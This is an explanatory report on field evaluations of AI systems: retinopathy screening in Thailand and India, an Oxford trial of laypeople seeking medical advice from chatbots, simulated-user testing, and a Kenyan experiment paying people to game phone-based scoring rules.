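A trial measures the outcomes that its designers thought of in advance. The Colorado researchers detected a fall in hospital visits because they had arranged to use hospital records. If the designers of an eye-screening trial assume that the internet works, they will not log upload times, and the trial will at best show that clinics screened fewer patients than expected. An observer can notice problems that nobody anticipated, because she can see patients who have been waiting since six in the morning and ask the nurse what is causing the delay. She can also notice a factor after seeing it only a few times, so 11 clinics can be enough.

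However, observation can't show how large each factor's effect is. Beede and colleagues could report that the system rejected more than a fifth of images, but not how many of those rejections were due to lighting, haste or the patients' eyes. These causes also tend to occur together. A crowded clinic may have no room for a dark screening area, so its nurses are both rushed and working in bright light. Nurses may also be more careful than usual when a researcher is present.

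An experiment can measure the effect of a factor such as lighting, but only after observers have identified it. A clinic could darken the screening room on randomly chosen days and compare the share of rejected images. To detect a fall from 21% to 15%, it would need about 640 patients under each condition, assuming one photograph per patient and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A busy clinic could recruit that many fairly quickly, though it would need more if patients seen on the same day tended to have similar results.

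### The Thai accuracy study

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand. It gave results immediately, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety measure. The researchers then compared the system's results and the regional specialists' readings with the judgments of a separate panel of specialists.

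| Vision-threatening retinopathy | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system caught about 91 and the regional specialists about 85, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). The differences in specificity and overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the system could read photographs from working clinics about as well as a specialist.

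The study is not evidence that Google had solved the problems found in the fieldwork. Although it came out two years after the fieldwork, it enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings. It also excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all.

The study counted rejected images, but its headline referral figure, 31.5% of patients, combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people with ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, puts the share of rejected images in this study at between 8% and 39%. The range probably reflects differences between clinics. If so, local conditions strongly affected the rejection rate, and an individual clinic could learn little from an average.

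In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) note that the study did not establish that patients were more likely to attend a referral when they got the result immediately, or that the system freed up staff. They add that it discussed slow connections and camera problems but offered no tested solutions. They also point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so pairing the system with those graders might give worse results than the study suggests.

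Thailand's Ministry of Public Health later sponsored a study of AI screening that included several of these missing measurements. The study's registration, last updated in September 2022, lists the share of patients who attend a referral, the system's downtime and failure rate, and its cost.

### The same detector in India

Google has since licensed the detector to two companies in India and one in Thailand. *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Eye Care in Low-Income Countries* (Worth, 2025) reports that the companies must provide six million free screenings over 10 years. The best evidence on the detector's routine use comes from the Aravind hospitals in southern India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and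 2023.

Among photographs clear enough to grade, the system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The researchers kept only images on which all three expert graders agreed, which may have removed some difficult cases. The system recommended a referral for all 146 patients with severe disease, though with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be about 2%.

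This perfect record is less impressive because a rejected image also leads to a referral. A system that rejected every photograph would miss nobody, but it would send patients on unnecessary journeys. The study did not report how many of the referred patients made the journey. The burden also depends on the site, because an ophthalmologist examined every patient at the large hospitals anyway, while patients at the diabetes clinics had only the photograph and the system's reading.

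The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, about the same share as in the Thai fieldwork, even though staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. Some of the rejected photographs may have been early attempts that staff later replaced.

The expert graders found 596 of the same photographs (13.1%) ungradable, while the system rejected 947, so the experts could read at least 351 of the photographs it rejected. More than a third of its rejections were therefore avoidable in principle, which supports the Thai nurses' complaint. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set a high quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that each institution could choose a different one. To choose well, an institution would need to know how much an unnecessary referral burdens its patients.

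The system also rejected photographs from older people more often, 32.5% for people over 60 compared with 14.9% for younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect clouding of the eye and pupils that did not widen fully, but could not measure either because the clinics had not photographed the front of the eye. Even after several years of routine use, the data did not include a likely cause of the rejections that a clinic could have recorded with one more photograph.

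### Workload and attendance in other programmes

The 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 past screenings in London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, but they wrongly flagged from 4.3% to 61.4% of people with no visible disease. If England's programme used the best system to decide which images human graders should see, about 77% of screenings would no longer need a human grader, compared with 26% for the worst. This was another test on stored images, from a programme that routinely widens patients' pupils, so it is weak evidence of how well the systems would work in the conditions of the Thai clinics.

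A Spanish study came closer to testing the software and its users together. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes how general practitioners used a tool that checked image quality and looked for disease. Across more than 42,000 patients, the doctors caught significantly more disease after they started using the tool, though they may also have gained experience over the same period.

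Researchers have also begun to measure attendance. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, which the Retinal Physician review cites, everyone offered AI screening at their usual clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Much of that gap comes from the trial's design, because one group was examined on the spot and the other had to go elsewhere. For the Thai patients, the harder step was follow-up after the photograph. The review also cites a pooled analysis in which AI screening increased the share of patients who attended follow-up appointments.

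## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

In the Thai clinics, a nurse took the photograph that the detector analysed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide without such help which symptoms to mention and what to do about the reply, so they are both operator and decision subject. What a layperson thinks to say affects the advice and would appear in a transcript, but it is an unmeasured variable in exam-style tests of medical chatbots because the question writer has already picked the relevant facts.

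*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. It tested how well people do when they seek medical advice from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models did well when the researchers gave them all the facts. But people who used the same models were no better at choosing what to do than people who relied on a search engine or their own knowledge, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

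### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including some irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out which information mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five actions for each: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest.

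The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

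Participants chose one of the five actions and named every condition they considered relevant to the choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was also on the doctors' list.

### What the models and the participants scored

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario for each model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
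| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

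None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Each comparison has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm from a chatbot.

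If the models gave longer lists of conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average, the scoring exaggerates the gap between them, because every extra guess is another chance to match the doctors' list. List length can't affect the choice of action, which allows only one answer. The models on their own chose the right action 56% of the time. The gap was smaller for this choice than for naming conditions, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

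### Where the right answers were lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of answers when the models had the whole scenario. Fewer than 35% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answer. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in conversations than with the whole scenario, and at least another 34 points lower in participants' final answers.

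To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

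Two participants who had the scenario about a bleed around the brain sent similar messages, but one chatbot said to seek emergency care and the other said to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of models responding inconsistently. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that the participant who got the right advice had stressed how suddenly the headache began, while the other hadn't mentioned it. A sudden start is one of the main signs that separate such a bleed from a migraine, so the second chatbot was missing an important fact, though it could have asked about it.

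The models also misinterpreted what people told them. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot began with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling a partial US telephone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some participants made the chatbot's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how many of the 26 lost answers were due to people leaving out information and how many were due to the models' mistakes.

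The later loss has a clearer cause. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. They seem to have had little information for judging the suggestions. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Users of Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions, although relevant conditions came up most often in their conversations.

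This limits how much a chatbot could gain by asking better questions. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as one came up in their conversations. If perfect questioning raised the share of conversations with a relevant condition from 69% to 95%, and that ratio held, about 48% of participants would name one, roughly the same as in the control group. To do much better than a search engine, the chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

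### Why exam questions didn't predict the results

Developers often cite scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on the 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people. For each scenario, they then compared each model's exam score with the score of the participants who had used that model.

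The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. It was also largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

An exam question gives the model the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and ends when the model picks an answer, so it skips both stages where right answers were lost in the trial. But noise may partly explain the lack of correlation, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, and scores based on so few questions are imprecise.

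### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial this way, with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It then held 300 conversations with the three chatbots and answered the same two questions.

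The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time. They did much better than the real participants on both measures and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulated patients' scores were too high and, more seriously for an evaluator, mostly didn't show which scenarios cause trouble. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 30 points better at choosing an action on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 10 points better. The link was even weaker for Command R+. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

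This is probably because telling a model to act as if it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge. GPT-4o can still identify which symptoms in a scenario matter, so it will tend to mention them, and it can recognise a good suggestion from the chatbot. Real participants struggled with both. Ten copies of one model also behave much more alike than ten members of the public do.

Similar problems appear outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave their information too early and seldom objected when the AI agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared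 with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

The effect on the agent's measured success was smaller. On tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with the best-matched simulator differed from those with people by about 10 percentage points, compared with 8 points between one group of people and another. Simulated users may therefore be adequate when every user has to supply the same few facts, such as an order number, but they are riskier in medicine, where the user may not know which facts matter.

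Researchers have tried to make simulated patients communicate less perfectly. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators rated the realism of such conversations at 4.05 out of 5. But a simulated patient can seem realistic and still leave out different facts than real patients do. It would be better to check, as Bean and colleagues did, whether the simulator and real people struggle with the same scenarios.

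### Role-play and real illness

The Oxford participants were not ill and worked from a written list of symptoms, whereas a sick person has to notice the symptoms first and may be in pain or frightened. But someone with a real headache knows how it feels, can answer questions that no scenario covers, and has a stronger reason to keep going than the £2.25 that participants earned. The trial could therefore have made chatbots look better or worse than they are in real use.

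The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help. A chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease that few people would think to search for.

A more obvious limit is that all three models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. The trial's results support that doubt for naming conditions, since the old models already named a relevant one about 95% of the time and had little room to improve. They had more room to improve on the choice of action, where even GPT-4o was wrong in more than a third of cases.

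### Have newer chatbots closed the gap?

The closest follow-up is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that enrolled 6,360 adults between April and July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed what was wrong and how urgent it was, and then answered again after using either a search engine or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Collecting answers before and after improves on the Oxford design because it can show how often a tool leads people to abandon a right answer. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases.

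The trial's registry entry describes the design but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the gap has shrunk. The researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search-engine users who finished in under three. Chatting may take longer, but the higher cutoff could also remove more of the careless participants from the chatbot group and make the chatbot look better.

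Other studies have tested newer models without users. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave 60 cases to the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, though it handled classic ones such as stroke correctly. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The advice can therefore depend on whether a user happens to repeat what family or friends said.

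Such scores depend partly on how researchers ask the question. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models averaged 63.6% with a constrained format and 70.1% with more natural wording. One constrained prompt told the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first, so a test like that can't show whether a chatbot would have found the missing fact.

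In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots respond to a vague first message. In July 2026, they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. It emerges only later that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, which points to a life-threatening complication.

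In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most of the first replies also asked questions, and 8 of the 12 asked at least three about urgency. But in the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication. Early advice can be safe, and the models corrected a patient's dangerous plan in 8 of the 9 conversations where one came up. The risk is that the patient reads a few reassuring lines about bland food and closes the chat before reaching the questions.

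The researchers then instructed the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice. None of the 12 first replies now began with home care. In the vomiting case, however, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication, which was the decisive fact.

Newer chatbots may well ask more questions than older ones did. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people in the United States put their own health questions to two versions of an AI, and the ordinary version asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. Hua and colleagues found a very different pattern a year later, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of question. The four scripted cases in Hua and colleagues' study also can't show how often patients leave something out, or whether they would act on better advice.

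### When the AI asks the questions

Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, is designed to ask questions and coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* describes how an earlier version starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and gradually narrows down the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the tool was right in 83% of very difficult simulated cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the tool was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%.

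This is a much harder test than an exam because the system has to work out what information it needs. If the Oxford chatbots had questioned people this way, one of them would probably have asked how suddenly the headache began.

The simulation leaves out the patient. Its cases come from records written by doctors, so the answers are clear and consistent. A real patient may misunderstand a question, forget a medicine, deny drinking or stop replying. The simulated case also ends with a diagnosis, while in the Oxford trial more than half of the lost answers were lost after the right condition had come up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is to follow.

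Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, points out that the doctors in Microsoft's comparison worked alone, although specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. In another simulation, *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 hard cases. The physicians were right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the models. The two studies used different cases and systems, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither is a general measure of how AI compares with doctors.

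### Chatbots with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Google's test of a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. It is evidence that patients can use such a system under supervision, but it did not test patients using one alone at home.

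A field experiment in China does have a comparison group. The booking system of a large public hospital in Sichuan randomly gave some patients a link to a medical chatbot about a day before their appointment. These patients had real symptoms and good reason to describe them well. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examines whether the chatbot helps patients explain their symptoms, and whether its built-in caution about medicines leads them to favour tests over drugs.

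But they had already decided to see a doctor, the decision the Oxford participants often got wrong. To test that decision with real illness, researchers would have to recruit people before they seek care and follow them, including those who stay at home. Many of those people would never get a diagnosis, so researchers would also have to arrange examinations to avoid the selective labels problem.

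## Paying people to game a scoring rule in Kenya

People who consulted chatbots in the Oxford trial had good reason to want accurate advice, but a loan applicant wants approval whether or not the lender's prediction is accurate, and may change the model's input data to get it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid people in Nairobi to game a set of scoring rules and measured how easily they could do it. They then used the measurements to design and test rules that would be less vulnerable to gaming.

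Earlier versions of the study appeared under other titles, including *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), and some of their estimates differ. The latest figures are in the 2025 paper and its online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

The experiment imitates a common kind of lending in Kenya, where apps offer small loans to people whose phone use suggests that they will repay. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money themselves, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid people according to what it predicted about them. The prediction set the payment directly, without an operator, so the experiment tested the model together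 with only its decision subjects.

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in the city. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, the apps people opened and how they charged the battery. A survey at enrolment recorded each person's income, marital status, score on a short reasoning test and other characteristics.

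### Three kinds of week

Every Wednesday, participants could opt in to a challenge that ran until the following Tuesday, and the researchers chose each person's challenge at random.

In a control week, everyone who uploaded their data received the same flat payment, so the data showed their natural behaviour. In a single-behaviour week, the app paid for one specific action, for example three shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. The rate varied at random, and sometimes the app deducted money for each action instead. The first 19 weeks of the study were all control or single-behaviour weeks.

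In the last eight weeks, the experiment tested full predictions. The app might offer a participant up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The rule was either a standard one or one built to withstand gaming, and it was either secret or disclosed. If it was secret, participants saw only the target and the maximum payment. If it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different numbers of calls or texts would earn. Every rule used at most three behaviours, so that people could read it on a small screen.

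Participants could have used what they learned one week in the next, the same interference problem that complicated the child-protection trials. To limit this, the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge after a disclosed one for the same target.

The design makes gaming easy to separate from improvement. Making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income, so a higher score in a paid week is gaming. The survey also recorded an outcome for everyone, regardless of the app's decision, so there were no selective labels. However, participants reported their own incomes, and a false report would count as a prediction error.

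### How far a payment moves behaviour

Suppose someone naturally makes x calls a week, and the app pays β for each call. If she makes x′ calls instead, the researchers assume that the change costs her (c/2)(x′ − x)² in effort, money and inconvenience. Her net gain is therefore

βx′ − (c/2)(x′ − x)².

The first few extra calls cost her little, and each further call costs more than the last. One more call earns β and adds c(x′ − x) to her costs. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

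x′ − x = β/c.

The number c is the manipulation cost. If it doubles, the same payment produces half the change. The researchers estimated c for 64 behaviours by comparing what people did at different rates of pay during the single-behaviour weeks. The table shows the formula's predictions for five of these behaviours when the app pays half a cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week |
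|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.03 | 17 |
| Texts received | 0.04 | 13 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| People who send a text | 6.04 | 0.08 |

The first row is sensitive to rounding. Björkegren and colleagues also give the cost for texts sent as 0.035, which implies about 14 extra texts. The order of the rows makes sense because a text costs almost nothing, a call costs more, and receiving a call requires someone else to make one. Texts received are nearly as easy to increase as texts sent, presumably because friends reply.

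At the other extreme, the estimated cost of lengthening one's average evening call by a second is 19,761, so a payment of a few cents would have essentially no effect. But the estimation method inflates costs when the data are noisy, so a huge estimate may mean that the researchers detected no response, rather than that nobody could respond.

A simpler analysis, without the cost model, gives similar results. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25, with a margin of error of about 32 either way. A joint test across all the behaviours gives strong evidence that people responded to the payments (p < 0.001). The response was roughly proportional to the payment, as the formula requires, but people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

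Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed others. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The final model leaves out these effects because the data were too noisy to estimate most of them.

Participants also differed in how well they could game the scoring rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability could shift a behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others.

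### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will provoke

A standard linear rule pays α + βx, where x is the natural behaviour in the stored data. If y is the payment a person ought to receive, the developer chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)².

The robust estimator replaces the natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule will cause, and minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

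The term β/c is the response derived above. Because it contains β, raising the weight on an input also raises the predicted gaming of that input. Nobody knows each person's c in advance, so the researchers averaged over the range of gaming ability they had estimated from the single-behaviour weeks.

An invented example shows why this changes the rule. A lender wants to pay each person one shilling for every call they would naturally make in a week, because natural calls match income perfectly. The number of natural calls has a standard deviation of 10 across people. Half of the people can't change how many calls they make. The other half have c = 0.05, so they make 20β extra calls when the rate is β.

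The standard rule pays one shilling per call, which is exactly right until people find out about it. Then half of them make 20 extra calls and are overpaid by 20 shillings. The robust rule pays only 0.59 shillings per call, plus a constant. It underpays people who naturally make many calls, but those who game it make only 12 extra calls, and the constant is low enough to offset the average amount they gain.

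| Typical error, in shillings | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0 | 5.4 |
| Half of the people game | 14.1 | 5.4 |

Gaming is hard to correct for because people differ in how good they are at it, so a large number of calls may indicate either a high income or a talent for gaming. If everyone were equally good at it, the lender could keep the standard rate and subtract the same amount from everyone. Gaming could even improve the predictions if the people the lender wants to find were also the best at it.

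### What the model predicted for income

The standard rule for income started from about 296 cents. It added 0.66 cents for each call made and 0.14 for each text received, and deducted 0.50 for each text sent, since people with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.10 cents, dropped the reward for texts received, and deducted 0.12 for each evening text. It kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.53 cents, because calls were about 14 times as hard to manipulate as texts sent.

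To score the rules, the researchers set a correct payment for each person, which rose with income up to a maximum of $10. The errors below are the typical gap between that payment and the one the person would receive under each rule. They are predictions from the model of behaviour.

| Predicted error for income | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.572 | $3.584 |
| Disclosed | $3.876 | $3.591 |

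The standard rule is better by about a cent if nobody changes their behaviour, but worse by about 29 cents once people know the rules and respond as the model predicts. A developer with only stored data would see the first row and choose the standard rule.

Both rules are poor, however. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. On a rough calculation, paying everybody the same amount would have given an error of about $3.62. The disclosed standard rule did worse than that, and the robust rule did better by only a few cents.

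The predicted damage also depends on a part of the model that is hard to estimate. By the formula, a person of average gaming ability could raise her payment under the standard rule by about nine cents, which is far too little to account for the increase in the error. Nearly all of the increase must come from a small number of people whom the model represents as exceptionally good at gaming. Björkegren and colleagues had to choose how much of this variation in gaming ability to include. When they included none, their model predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than one that ignored gaming.

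### What happened when people faced the rules

The observed errors come from the rules that participants actually faced in the last eight weeks, which differed slightly from the final versions above.

| Observed error | Income, standard | Income, robust | All targets, standard | All targets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.549 | $3.525 | $3.780 | $3.710 |
| Disclosed | $3.675 | $3.484 | $4.641 | $4.130 |

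Across all targets, the disclosed robust rules had an error 51 cents (11%) lower than the disclosed standard rules (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, but each rule had fewer than 100 weekly results, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.495). Contrary to the prediction, the robust rules also did slightly better when the rules were secret, though those differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

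The result for all targets does not seem to depend on participants having been paid earlier for particular actions. The disclosed robust rules still had the lower error, $4.11 compared with $4.68, among people who had never had a single-behaviour week involving the inputs of the rule they faced.

The same figures show how much accuracy an institution loses by telling people the rule. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by 9.3%, with a margin of about 8 points. This increase is smaller partly because the robust rule is better. Disclosing the robust rules raised their error by 11% compared with keeping them secret.

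The researchers chose targets that they could describe simply and predict reasonably well, and preferred those for which the standard and robust rules differed. They acknowledge in the appendix that this tends to select rules that are easy to manipulate. The benefit for a typical target would probably be smaller.

Participants also had trouble uploading data during the first two weeks of the final stage, and a server failure destroyed most of one week's data, so the researchers excluded that week. A coding error slightly distorted the assumed range of gaming ability until the last week. These problems seem to have had little effect on the rules. By the researchers' calculation, the median robust rule they used still offered 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

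### Are there simpler defences?

An institution that fears gaming could drop the inputs that are easiest to change. When the researchers restricted the standard income rule to the half of behaviours with the highest manipulation costs, its predicted error after disclosure was $3.602, compared with $3.876 for the unrestricted rule and $3.591 for the robust one. The restriction would achieve 27 cents of the robust rule's 29-cent reduction in error. For scores on the reasoning test, where the dropped behaviours held useful information, the restricted rule was no better than the unrestricted rule after gaming.

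Designers need to know which inputs to drop, and finding out through 19 weeks of experiments is expensive. The researchers therefore asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various payments. One suggested phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day. The guesses were only loosely related to the measured costs, with a correlation of 0.30, but a robust rule built on them still achieved most of the improvement for income, with a predicted error of $3.644. The guesses didn't help with the reasoning test.

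Companies usually keep the rule secret and retrain it whenever behaviour changes. Retraining is part of a wider topic called performative prediction, named after a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. The topic covers any case in which using a model changes the data that the model is supposed to predict. A rule is stable if refitting it to the data that results from using it gives the same rule again.

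If the invented lender refits the standard rule to each new round of gamed data, its rate per call goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles near 0.68. That rule is stable, but its typical error is 5.6 shillings, compared with 5.4 for the robust rule. Each refit treats people's latest behaviour as fixed, so the lender never accounts for the fact that a lower rate would provoke less gaming.

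Retraining can also fail to settle on a single rule. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, with three behaviours, the rule was still alternating between two very different versions after 1,000 rounds. Each version was accurate on the data used to fit it but did badly once people responded to it. In simulations using the costs estimated in Kenya, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

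Retraining more often may not prevent gaming. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) presents a mathematical model of lenders and applicants who repeatedly adapt to each other. When lenders adapted faster, most unqualified applicants could end up faking their information. Lenders also tended to become stricter over time, which forced good applicants to spend effort proving themselves. Better detection of faking reduced these harms, as did telling rejected applicants what they could genuinely improve. The model has not been compared with real lenders, so it identifies a possible danger but doesn't show how common it is.

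### Cut-offs and people who do not calculate

The Kenyan app paid a little more for each extra call, whereas a lender often says only yes or no. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied that case in *Strategic Classification* (2016), which gave its name to a field of research. The institution announces a rule, and people then decide whether to spend money or effort changing their inputs to get a yes. The institution therefore needs a rule that will work after people respond. Finding a rule close to the best possible is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where the money or effort needed to change inputs follows certain patterns.

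Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose natural score is at least 600, and everyone is willing to game their score by up to 40 points to be approved. With a cut-off of 600, everyone with a natural score of 560 or more gets approved. If the lender raises the cut-off to 640, only people with a natural score of 600 or more will reach it, as the lender wanted. But those between 600 and 639 now have to game their score to be approved, even though they already met the lender's standard.

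This solution relies on everyone calculating correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it fails when they don't. An applicant with a natural score of 610 who doesn't game the system is wrongly rejected, which the researchers call over-defence. An applicant at 580 who overrates the prize and puts in 60 points of effort is wrongly approved, which they call under-defence.

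Their alternative draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people give losses more weight than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and exaggerate small probabilities. On a standard census dataset, a model trained on the assumption that people game it rationally was right 78.5% of the time when simulated people behaved rationally and 72.4% when they did not. The alternative was right 81.5% of the time with the irrational people, but only 75.3% with the rational ones.

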